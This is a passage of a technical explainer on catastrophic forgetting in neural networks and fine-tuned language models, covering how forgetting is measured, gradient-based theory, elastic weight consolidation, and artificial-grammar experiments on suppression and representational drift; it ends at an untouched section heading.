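# Catastrophic forgetting and the robustness of fine-tuned models

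## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains further on new data. Psychologists modelling human memory drew attention to it around 1990, in networks with a few dozen units. Language models can also get worse at some of what they learned from a broad body of text when they train further on narrower data.

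Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced a simple case in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small language model on passages that were each randomly in English or French, and it learned to write both. When they continued the training with English text only, the model soon stopped writing French. The network may have lost its ability to write French, or it may still have the ability but not use it. Reading the model's output isn't enough to tell which, because the output is in English either way.

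The difference matters in practice. A developer who adapts a model to medical questions wants it to keep its other skills. If one disappears from the output, the developer also wants to know how long it will take to restore. A developer who trains a model to stop giving dangerous instructions worries instead that the ability could easily be restored. Luo and colleagues point out that suppressing an unwanted behaviour does not ensure that the representations behind it are gone.

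### Weights, training and the parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Each training step compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. It then changes each weight slightly in that direction. Repeating this step, often millions of times, is called gradient descent.

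The training procedure does not protect the network's earlier abilities. The loss is computed only on the current batch, but each step changes weights that other abilities also depend on. If every batch is in English, for example, the loss never includes errors on French.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. Everything after it is post-training. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. There are two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward scores them, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot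 it did well has no effect on them. Catastrophic forgetting therefore comes from training, unlike a chatbot losing the thread of a long conversation.

As text passes through the network, each layer produces a pattern of activations. A representation is a pattern that encodes something about the input, such as that a sentence is French or that its subject is plural. The readout is the last part of the network, which turns the final representation into output probabilities. A change in the readout alone could make a model stop writing French, even if its representations of French sentences stayed much the same.

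### The first experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a network that did sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes the experiment. The network first trained on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts, with no further practice on the ones facts. Within one to five learning trials on the twos facts, its score on the ones facts dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more trials the score was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones facts right.

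Some interference was unsurprising because people show it too. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal". They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables and gradually forgot the first list. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, and it lost the first list surprisingly quickly and completely.

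Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied a different kind of memory, the ability to tell items one has studied from items one has not. His networks were encoders. Kortge (1990), who used a very similar design in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, explains that an encoder learns to reproduce its input through a middle layer with fewer units than the input. A close match between input and output is taken as a sign that the item is familiar. The items are presented one after another and are never repeated, because a person in such an experiment reads the list only once.

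Ratcliff's networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they were trained on new ones. More learning also did not reliably help them tell old items from new and sometimes made them worse at it, whereas people get better with more study time. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with some memory already in place, but none solved these problems. The amount of forgetting depended on the set-up. Kortge ran ordinary training on a list of 15 patterns and saw much less forgetting than Ratcliff had seen with eight. He tentatively attributed the difference to Ratcliff's smaller starting weights and his use of activations that ran from 0 to 1 instead of symmetrically around zero, which makes the patterns for different items overlap more.

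French treats these results as an instance of an older problem, the stability–plasticity problem, which is how to build a system that takes in new input without being radically disrupted by it. A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry doesn't change the old ones, but it can't answer a question that isn't in the table. A network can generalise to new questions because it uses one shared set of weights, and French attributes the forgetting to the same sharing.

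Early scoring was also strict. An old item counted as remembered only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target value, so an output with one wrong unit scored no better than noise. A score of zero was weak evidence that the network had retained nothing about the old items, and researchers soon found networks that scored zero and then relearned those items very quickly.

### Putting a number on the loss

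The basic definition needs two test runs. Forgetting on a task is the accuracy before the new training minus the accuracy after it. Backward transfer, in the sense in which the term appears below, is a gain on an old task from new training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use one signed quantity for both, so that a large negative backward transfer is catastrophic forgetting. For a model that learns T tasks in sequence they compute

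BWT = average over the first T − 1 tasks of (accuracy at the end − accuracy just after learning that task).

The measured amount of forgetting depends on which earlier accuracy is used as the starting point. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the loss from the best accuracy the model ever had on the task. In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 after the first round of training, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of three further tasks. The model has lost 0.3 from its peak but only 0.2 from its initial accuracy, because learning the second task improved its accuracy on the first by 0.1 and it later lost that gain too.

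Any forgetting score also depends on how much there was to lose. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on 20 tasks in turn, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes it was −0.40. That looks like a fivefold worsening, but the published averages imply that the network had reached an accuracy of only about 0.6 on each task in the first case and about 0.8 in the second, so it had further to fall. (It did end up worse in absolute terms too: final average accuracy went from 0.53 to 0.43.)

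Freezing a model's weights would reduce forgetting to zero, but it would also prevent the model from learning. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also report intransigence, which is the model's shortfall on a new task compared with a reference model trained on all the tasks' data together. They note that in practice reducing one usually increases the other, which is a measurable form of the stability–plasticity problem.

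All these measures start from average accuracy, which can hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning, then loses 15 of those correct answers and gains 15 new ones. Its score is still 70, so by the basic definition it has forgotten nothing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count changes question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that go from wrong to right. Both are 15% in the example. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) had already raised a related objection for classifiers, that a difference in accuracy cannot distinguish forgetting from confusion between similar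 classes.

When forgetting is counted question by question, lucky guesses can inflate the figure. A model that scores 70% on a 100-question test with four options per question probably gets about 60 answers right from knowledge and 10 by guessing on the other 40. Some of those 10 will turn wrong on the next run even if the model's knowledge has not changed. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of lucky guesses (10%) by the overall error rate after training (30%). Subtracting the resulting 3 points from the raw figure of 15% leaves 12% as forgetting.

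That correction is probably too small. If the model had to guess on a question before, it will probably have to guess again, and a fresh guess among four options fails three times in four, not three times in ten. Even if the model's knowledge had not changed, seven or eight of the ten lucky answers would have become wrong, which is about half of the apparent loss. Harmon and colleagues say their formula assumes that the guesses before and after are independent, but this assumption seems to fail in a way that makes forgetting look larger.

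### Three readings of a falling score

Even a perfect count of lost answers measures only the model's outputs, and Harmon and colleagues note that their measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. For example, a model specialised for programming may respond to a question about who was president of the United States and then continue into code, often with answers embedded in it, which makes the real answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduces the problem.

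For the model that no longer writes French, at least three states of the network would explain the same collapse in its French score:

- The information is erased. The weights no longer hold what the model needs to tell French grammar from noise, and it would have to learn the language again from the beginning.
- The information is stored but out of reach. Ordinary input no longer brings it into play, though an unusual prompt or a little retraining might.
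- The model can still use its French but favours other outputs. A French paragraph in the prompt would still help it to predict the English sentence that follows; it just gives French continuations a very low probability.

Behavioural forgetting is a loss visible in the model's outputs, and it occurs in all three cases. Representational forgetting is a loss of the internal information or structure that supported the old performance, as in the first case. Forgetting is spurious when the knowledge is still there and can be recovered, as in the other two cases. The second and third cases are not sharply distinct, and a network can move from one state to another during training. In the bilingual experiment, French disappeared from the output well before the model's internal handling of French broke down.

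Researchers have four main tests for telling these states apart.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Output score:** repeat the old test | The ability no longer appears under ordinary conditions | Knowledge the model has but does not express; correct answers in a form the scorer cannot read |
| **Changed prompt:** ask in another way, or add worked examples | A success suggests that the knowledge survived | Knowledge that needs a prompt nobody tried; examples that teach the task afresh |
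| **Linear probe:** train a simple classifier on the activations | The activations still contain the information | Whether the model makes any use of it; information in a form too complex for a simple classifier |
| **Relearning speed:** retrain on the old task and time it | Something useful for the task survived | What exactly survived; a general head start that has nothing to do with the old task |

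Changing the prompt takes the least work of these after the plain score, but the result can depend heavily on which change the tester picks. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) illustrates this with unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge. The model's recall of facts depended partly on a component of the weights shared by several languages and partly on smaller components specific to each. Removing the shared component made the model lose the facts across languages, while removing the component for one language mostly damaged recall in that language. A tester who used only that language could have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone from the model.

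Linear probes avoid the choice of prompt because they bypass the output. But a probe is itself a trained model, and with enough data and activations it may work out the answer from raw input features that the network merely passes along. Running the same probe on the network before fine-tuning, or on an untrained network, helps show how much of the probe's success comes from what the network learned.

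Relearning speed especially needs a control, because a network that quickly relearns German may have retained some German or may just learn any language quickly. *Lost but not erased* (2026) controls for this by comparing speech models switched abruptly from German to French with models switched from English to French. The models previously trained on German reached 70% accuracy in German sooner. Since both groups had learned an earlier language and gone through a switch, the advantage most likely came from the earlier German training.

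Slow relearning is harder to interpret. The network may have lost what it learned, but long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new. Luo and colleagues cite work that links this loss of plasticity to large weights. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would have to train the same network on a task it has never seen and check whether it learns that slowly too.

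## Theory: why training on new data damages old performance

Most theories of forgetting begin with a single training step on a new task and work out its effect on the loss for an old one. Call the old task A and the new task B. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If g_A and g_B are the two tasks' gradients, a step of gradient descent on B with step size η changes the weights by −η g_B. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its slope for each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights. So

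change in the loss on A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

Training on B improves A when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product g_A · g_B positive. If the gradients are at right angles, the dot product is zero and A is unaffected. If they are opposed, it is negative and the loss on A rises. Developers can deliberately produce opposed gradients to make a model that collapses when trained on chosen data.

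Language models seem to follow this rule at least roughly. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained models on questions they had got wrong, then retested them on questions they had got right. Among the old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new data, the third with the strongest opposition accounted for most of the forgetting. The rule predicts this pattern, though the evidence is only correlational.

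Model size may matter because a larger model has more directions available, and two random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compares gradients from general text with gradients from a task the researchers had added to the training data, on the neurons that mattered most for that task. The average similarity was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and almost exactly zero in one with a billion. This suggests that in the small model, updates for ordinary text kept disturbing the weights the task relied on, although a positive average isn't by itself evidence of harm.

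### The step that the optimiser takes

Few developers use plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of past gradients (its momentum), and each update typically combines 90% of that average with 10% of the current gradient. The rule still works if we replace −η g_B with the actual change in the weights.

Momentum can cause forgetting even when the current gradients oppose it. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of texts and then to classify news by topic. They recomputed the effect of every update in 13 of the runs. Over each run, the current gradients on the new task pushed towards keeping the old answers probable, but the older gradients stored in the momentum pushed the other way, and the old answers became less probable. Resetting the momentum lowered the final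 loss on the old task in longer runs, so the stored gradients were a cause of the forgetting. Measuring only g_A · g_B would have missed this effect because it leaves out the momentum.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, and the weights (1, 0) solve it exactly. Task B also has one example, the input (0.8, 0.6) with target 0. With these weights, the model outputs 0.8 on task B, an error of 0.8.

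The gradient of the squared error on B is always a multiple of B's input, so training on B can only move the weights along the direction (0.8, 0.6). The error on B reaches zero after the weights move by −0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.64, −0.48), which leaves them at (0.36, −0.48). The output on task A is now 0.36 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.64², or about 0.41.

Training on B damaged performance on A even though the model had enough capacity for both tasks. The weights (1, −4/3) give exactly 1 on A and exactly 0 on B. Training didn't reach them because many pairs of weights solve B, and gradient descent stopped at the pair closest to where it started. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this tendency to stop at the closest solution to study linear models of any size that have more weights than a task needs.

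If the model trains on A and then B a second time, its squared error on A ends at 0.17 instead of 0.41, and further rounds bring the weights closer to (1, −4/3). Evron and colleagues prove that when a linear model cycles through a fixed set of tasks that one set of weights can solve, even the worst-case forgetting shrinks towards zero. They also show how to construct sequences in which a model that sees each task only once forgets almost everything.

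### Curvature and elastic weight consolidation

The first-order rule has a gap, which the example also shows. At the weights (1, 0) the error on A is as low as it can go, so g_A is zero and the rule predicts that the first step on B does no harm. Once the weights have moved, g_A is no longer zero and it opposes g_B. To see the damage in advance one needs the next term in the expansion. For a change δ in the weights,

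change in the loss on A ≈ g_A · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the table of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the loss for every pair of weights. At a minimum of the loss, the first term is zero, so only the curvature term remains. In the example, the loss on A is (w₁ − 1)², which has a curvature of 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The formula gives ½ × 2 × 0.64² ≈ 0.41, the loss found above. The second weight moved by 0.48 without changing the loss on A.

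This suggests a remedy: hold the weights that A depends on and let the others move. A large network has too many pairs of weights for anyone to store H in full, so Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, keep one number per weight. Their method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They treat training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. If the data for A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

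log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + a constant.

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B. Everything there is to know about A is in the second, which is too complicated to compute exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) with a bell curve centred on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A, with a separate width for each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so finding the most probable weights becomes minimising

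L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull grows in proportion to how far the weight has moved. F_i sets how quickly the pull grows for weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

F_i, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the squared derivative of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to weight i, averaged over the data. It measures how strongly a small change in that weight alters the probability of an answer. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of the loss, but it can be computed from first derivatives alone, which takes little compute. For image classifiers, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate.

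The source of the answers y also matters. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, draws them from the model's own predictions, whereas some implementations use the correct answers in the data. The two-weight model makes no error on A, so with the correct answers every slope is zero and the penalty would protect neither weight. If the answers are instead drawn from the model's output plus random noise of variance 1, F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty then holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free to move, so EWC reaches the minimum at (1, −4/3), the solution that plain training missed.

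EWC works perfectly in that example because A depends on only one weight. If A's input were (1, 1), the output would be the sum of the two weights. Raising one weight by d and lowering the other by d would then leave the output unchanged, but EWC would still penalise the change. Raising both by d would add 4d² to the squared error, but a penalty that is accurate for changes to a single weight would add up to only 2d². EWC misses these interactions between weights because it keeps only one number for each weight.

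On real tasks, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) greatly reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned both. On sets of ten Atari games, a single network with EWC learned to play several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks.

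They then tested F directly by adding noise to the weights of a network that played one game. Noise that was weaker on the weights with high F did less harm than uniform noise, so F does identify important weights. But noise in directions that F implied would have no effect did as much harm as the noise scaled by F. They concluded that the method underestimates the importance of some weights.

### How far a local approximation reaches

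Both expansions describe the loss near one setting of the weights, but fine-tuning may move the weights well outside that region. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how small changes to the weights of language models affected the models' margin on individual facts (the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its closest rival). A first-order model's predictions for new small changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured effects. But the researchers' five preregistered predictions about forgetting all failed. In one language model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the approximation.

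They still got a useful result from this approach. For each fact, they estimated how much its sensitivity to the weights would change during a run. Where this change was smaller than the fact's margin of safety, they could compute an upper limit on the probability of forgetting, and the limit held in all 112 conditions they tested. The test is cautious, since the model also retained most of the facts that did not qualify. Other researchers avoid expanding the loss and instead predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the old model's outputs and the new one's, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

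### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

One might expect forgetting to shrink steadily as two tasks become more alike. The two-weight model shows why it need not. Suppose the weights (1, −m) solve both tasks, keep m fixed, and let α be the angle between the two inputs, so that B's input is (cos α, sin α). After training on A the weights are (1, 0), and the output on B is wrong by m sin α. Training on B removes this error by moving the weights a distance m sin α along B's input. The part of that move that falls on the first weight is m sin α cos α, so

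squared error on A = m² sin²α cos²α.

This is zero at 0° and at 90° and largest at 45°. If the inputs are nearly parallel, solving A has nearly solved B already and little correction is needed. If they are nearly perpendicular, B needs a large correction, but hardly any of it reaches the weight that A uses. At intermediate angles the correction is sizeable and much of it lands on A. (The worked example has m = 4/3, sin α = 0.6 and cos α = 0.8, which gives 0.41 again.)

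The result depends heavily on keeping m fixed, which guarantees that a moderate set of weights solves both tasks. Forgetting is worst when similar inputs have conflicting targets. If B's target stays at 0 while its input turns towards A's, the two tasks end up with different targets for the same input, and the error on A rises to 1.

Evron and colleagues prove that, for two linear tasks that share a solution, training on the second is guaranteed not to harm performance on the first, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0° or 90°. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues had suggested that more similar tasks carry more risk, but Evron and colleagues attribute that conclusion to a loose upper bound. However, they find that after many rounds of alternating between the tasks, the most similar pairs do have the most forgetting left, because each round corrects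 so little.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studies a network that can learn new features, which linear models cannot do. Each of the two tasks has a fixed "teacher" network that labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns to match first one teacher and then the other. The student has one layer of hidden units, shared between the tasks, and a separate readout for each task. It never sees the same input twice, and it has enough units to represent both teachers. Task similarity is the cosine between the weights that the two teachers apply to their inputs.

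Forgetting was again greatest at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can use separate units for two unrelated teachers but cannot easily separate two correlated ones. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) develops this idea into a trade-off between re-using old units and activating new ones. It also reports that at intermediate similarity, alternating old and new examples can work worse than restarting from a fresh network.

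Tasks can be similar in their features or in their readouts. For example, deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 could use the same features with different readouts. When Lee and colleagues varied feature and readout similarity separately, the combination that caused the least forgetting depended on when they measured it. The peak loss was smallest with unrelated features and identical readouts, whereas the loss at the end of training was smallest when both were identical. For most fixed levels of one kind of similarity, forgetting was still greatest at an intermediate level of the other.

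Later work has narrowed the conditions for the peak. For linear models, *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds it only when the model has many more weights than it needs. Near the minimum number, forgetting moves in only one direction as task similarity increases. In *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) extend the teacher–student analysis to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They find the peak when the switch to task B comes early, before hidden units have specialised in particular features of task A. After specialisation, forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more similar, and LoRA loses its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

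*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) shows no peak in forgetting either. Its upper bounds on forgetting never fall as the tasks become less similar, and in its experiments forgetting rose with the number of classes that the two tasks did not share. The bounds alone wouldn't contradict the earlier results, because forgetting can fall while its upper bound rises. The experiments are stronger evidence against those results, but they measure similarity by unshared classes rather than by the angle between features. There is no agreed way to measure the similarity of two tasks on any of these scales for a pretrained language model, so the theory is a poor guide to which fine-tuning data will be safe.

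Most of the exact results also cover either linear models or the "lazy" regime, where a network's weights barely move from their starting point. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) derives bounds for two-layer networks but leaves open the case where the features change. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions, but its results are also bounds on the loss.

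### One loss, several explanations

All of these theories predict how much the loss on A will rise. According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), such work succeeds in predicting which combinations of tasks cause forgetting but does not explain what happens to the representations. Even in the two-weight model, the loss does not show how much knowledge of A remains. The error on A is 0.41, but multiplying the output by about 2.8 would solve A again.

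Suppose a language model is given a question with two permitted answers, "positive" and "negative", and fine-tuning cuts the probability of the right one to 5%. The loss on the question is the same wherever the other 95% goes, but the damage differs. If it goes to the wrong answer, the model now favors the wrong answer. If it goes to unrelated words, with almost nothing on the wrong answer, the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one but has mostly stopped giving either.

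Ruscio and colleagues measured the two effects separately and found mostly the second. Probability moved away from the old answers in all 18 of their runs, while the models' ability to choose between those answers improved in 16. In three runs of one model, accuracy fell to zero when the model could produce any word, but was 63%, 78% and 81% when it had to choose between the two old answers, where guessing would give about 50%. This restricted test still measures only the model's output, so neither the test nor a theory that predicts its results can show whether a model that now chooses wrongly has lost the information or still carries it in its activations.

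## Experiments with artificial grammars and two languages

To look for knowledge that no longer reaches the output, researchers need to know exactly what the model learned. Nobody has a complete list of the rules of French, so Luo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on an artificial language whose rules they drew at random. They trained a model on the whole language, deleted half the rules and continued training on what was left. Then they looked for the deleted rules separately in the model's output and in its activations.

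### A language with known rules

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) devised this model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to study how much data deep networks need to learn hierarchical tasks. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) adapted it to next-token prediction in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*.

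Each sentence starts as a single hidden symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with a pair, and this continues down to the tokens the model reads. Each symbol has several rules, all equally likely, so the pairs it can turn into are synonyms. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so anyone with the rules can work back from a sentence to its root.

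A toy version with two levels and two rules per symbol looks like this:

| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| A (root) | p q | r p |
| B (root) | q p | q r |
| C (root) | r r | p p |
| p | x y | z z |
| q | x x | y z |
| r | z y | y x |

The kept rules expand root A to p q and then to x y x x. The deleted rule for p gives z z x x instead, with the same hidden symbols. The full grammar allows 24 of the 81 possible strings of four tokens. Without the deleted rules, only three remain: x y x x, x x x y and z y z y.

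In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues used a grammar that produced 16-token sentences through four levels of rules. Each level had 24 symbols, with six rules per symbol. To make a restricted grammar, they kept three of each symbol's six rules, which cut the number of possible sentences from about 11 trillion to about 344 million. They trained a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar for a million steps, with 128 new sentences per step, and then on the restricted grammar for up to 10 million steps. The restricted data contained no new rules, and the loss had no special penalty for using deleted ones.

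Because the researchers knew the rules, they could parse everything the model wrote and count how often each level used a deleted rule. They could also change a single hidden rule without changing the rest of the sentence. They measured representations with a method from *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), swapping one kept rule for a deleted synonym and comparing the activations just before the last token. In the toy grammar, this means comparing x y x with z z x, which should both end in x. If the network treats x y and z z as synonyms, the similarity between its activations for the two is close to 1. As a low reference point, they swapped in a different symbol altogether, as in x x x, which should end in y.

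Their remaining measure was the loss on the last token when deleted rules appeared only in the context. After z z x, the kept rules allow either x or y. Only a model that still treats z z as a form of p can predict that q comes next and that the last token is x. The best possible loss can be computed from the grammar.

### Output first, representations much later

At the start of fine-tuning, half of the rules the model used in its sentences were absent from the fine-tuning data. That share soon fell to nearly zero at every level, first at the bottom and last at the root. The model wrote some ungrammatical sentences early on but few later, so it had replaced the removed rules with the kept ones rather than with errors.

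The similarity between deleted rules and their kept synonyms stayed close to 1 during all of this. It began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time for all three levels tested. The model's predictions changed on the same schedule. Its loss on sentences built entirely from deleted rules rose early and kept rising. But when deleted rules appeared only in the context, the loss first fell and then stayed near the best possible value until the similarity dropped, so for a long time the model could still interpret deleted rules that it did not generate.

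Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sentence from the full grammar and let it write the second half. Even when the first half contained deleted rules, the model wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules, and the result usually matched the root of the sentence correctly. A tester who only looked for deleted rules in the output would have missed that the model was still using its knowledge of them to choose its continuation. Much later in training, the two halves often no longer fit together, almost always when the first half contained deleted rules.

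The late drop in similarity shows that the network no longer represents a deleted rule in the same way as its synonyms, but it does not establish erasure, because the information could survive in another form. Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the hidden symbol, and these failed at about the same time. But they fitted the probes only on sentences with kept rules, so a probe fitted on the deleted rules might have succeeded for longer. The experiment does show that the model eventually lost the ability to use the deleted rules for prediction.

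### What sets the speed of suppression

Deleted rules took longer to disappear from the output at higher levels and when more rules remained. If m_keep is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level counted from the bottom, the time to suppression grew roughly as

t ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2).

With three rules kept, each extra level multiplies the time by √3, or about 1.7, so suppression should take about 5.2 times as long at the root as at the bottom. Luo and colleagues found that this scaling lined up the curves for grammars with six, eight or ten rules per symbol when they kept half the rules. In a smaller grammar, where they kept two, four or six of eight rules, it also lined up the points at which the curves began to fall.

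Their explanation starts with the size of the first training signal. At the bottom level, a token has on average six possible partners, each with a probability of about 1/6. After the deletion it has three, each with a probability of about 1/3. The deleted partners lose 1/6 and the kept ones gain as much, which is a large error for the model to correct. At the root, the link between the context and the next token runs through four choices of rule. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 such paths before the deletion and 3⁴ = 81 after it, but they end in only 24 different tokens. Many paths lead to each token, so their differences mostly average out. With v symbols and m rules per symbol before the deletion, the typical change in the probability of a token is

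√[(1/v)(1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)].

This gives about 8 percentage points at the bottom level and 2 at the root. If the time to suppression is inversely proportional to this signal, the scaling law follows when m_keep is much smaller than m. That condition doesn't hold very well here, because half of the rules remain. The full expression predicts a ratio of 3.8 rather than 5.2 between the root and the bottom level.

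A larger gap in the theory is its assumption that the network's features stay fixed and only a linear readout learns, which Luo and colleagues consider justified only for the bottom level. They tested this by training a linearised copy of the network, a first-order approximation around the pretrained weights. Deleted rules at the bottom level began to disappear from its output at the same time as in the real network, but those at higher levels took longer. So the real network's features must be adapting in a way that speeds up suppression, even though the similarity between synonyms hardly changes. No one has yet explained why the simple law still fits at the higher levels.

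Suppression also depended much less on level than the original learning had. In pretraining, the time to learn a level grew about sixfold with each level above the second. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute this kind of slowdown to sampling noise. Correlations between tokens weaken with each level, and the number of examples needed to detect a correlation grows as the inverse square of its size. Luo and colleagues think fine-tuning avoids this slowdown because the model already represents the hidden symbols.

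The order of the levels may depend on the grammar. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) finds that transformers learn dense grammars level by level but sparse ones in a single step. Luo and colleagues tested only grammars that permit between a quarter and about half of all possible pairs.

### Why the representations drift

Once the network's output no longer reflects the deleted rules, the training data no longer favors any particular representation of them. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the average gradient then neither damages nor protects those representations. But each batch is a random sample, so each update also contains noise, which gradually moves the weights away from their starting values.

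The learning rate η gives a way to test this. The Adam optimiser rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive steps point the same way, the weight travels a distance of about ηt after t steps. If they point in random directions, most of them cancel and it travels only about η√t. To cover a distance d therefore takes

- about d/η steps under a steady push
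- about (d/η)² steps under noise.

Luo and colleagues used learning rates (η) of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Cutting the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ should make a change driven by a steady push take about 3.3 times as long, and one driven by noise about 11 times as long. When the team rescaled time by η, the suppression curves coincided, as expected for a steady push, whereas the curves for similarity and probe accuracy coincided under rescaling by η², as expected for noise. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights grew as √t, which also fits noise.

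If the number of steps needed for suppression grows as 1/η and the number needed for representational loss grows as 1/η², then a lower learning rate η widens the gap between them. A developer who stops training as soon as the output has changed should therefore damage the representations less at a low rate than at a high one.

Another possible cause was that training kept making the deleted rules less likely, since the usual loss can always fall a little further when an already unlikely token becomes even less likely. Luo and colleagues removed this pressure by ignoring any wrong token once its score (the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant) was more than 8 below the highest, which makes it at least about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. With this bounded loss, the use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The similarity and the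 probe accuracy still declined just as before, which rules out continued suppression as the cause. The evidence for noise in particular comes more from the learning-rate results.

Neuroscientists had already studied similar changes in the brain. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a lasting change in how a network represents a task while its performance on that task stays the same. By this definition, the artificial-grammar model drifts with respect to the restricted grammar, which it still predicts well, and forgets with respect to the full one. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) analyzed drift mathematically in a small linear network. Many settings of the network's weights give the same minimum loss, and sampling noise moves the network among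 them in a random walk. Representations of frequently presented inputs drift more slowly. If this carries over to transformers, rules that have disappeared from the data should have little protection from drift.

The exponent is not always 2. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, the rate of drift is proportional to η³, so the same cut in the learning rate would slow drift about 37 times. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that the rate is proportional to η² if the noise pushes the weights directly along the set of equally good solutions, and to η³ if the noise only pushes them off that set and they move along it as a side effect. Both results are for learning rules without Adam's rescaling, so they don't contradict Luo and colleagues' measurements, but a developer using a different optimiser shouldn't assume the 1/η²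 scaling.

### Two ways to change the drift

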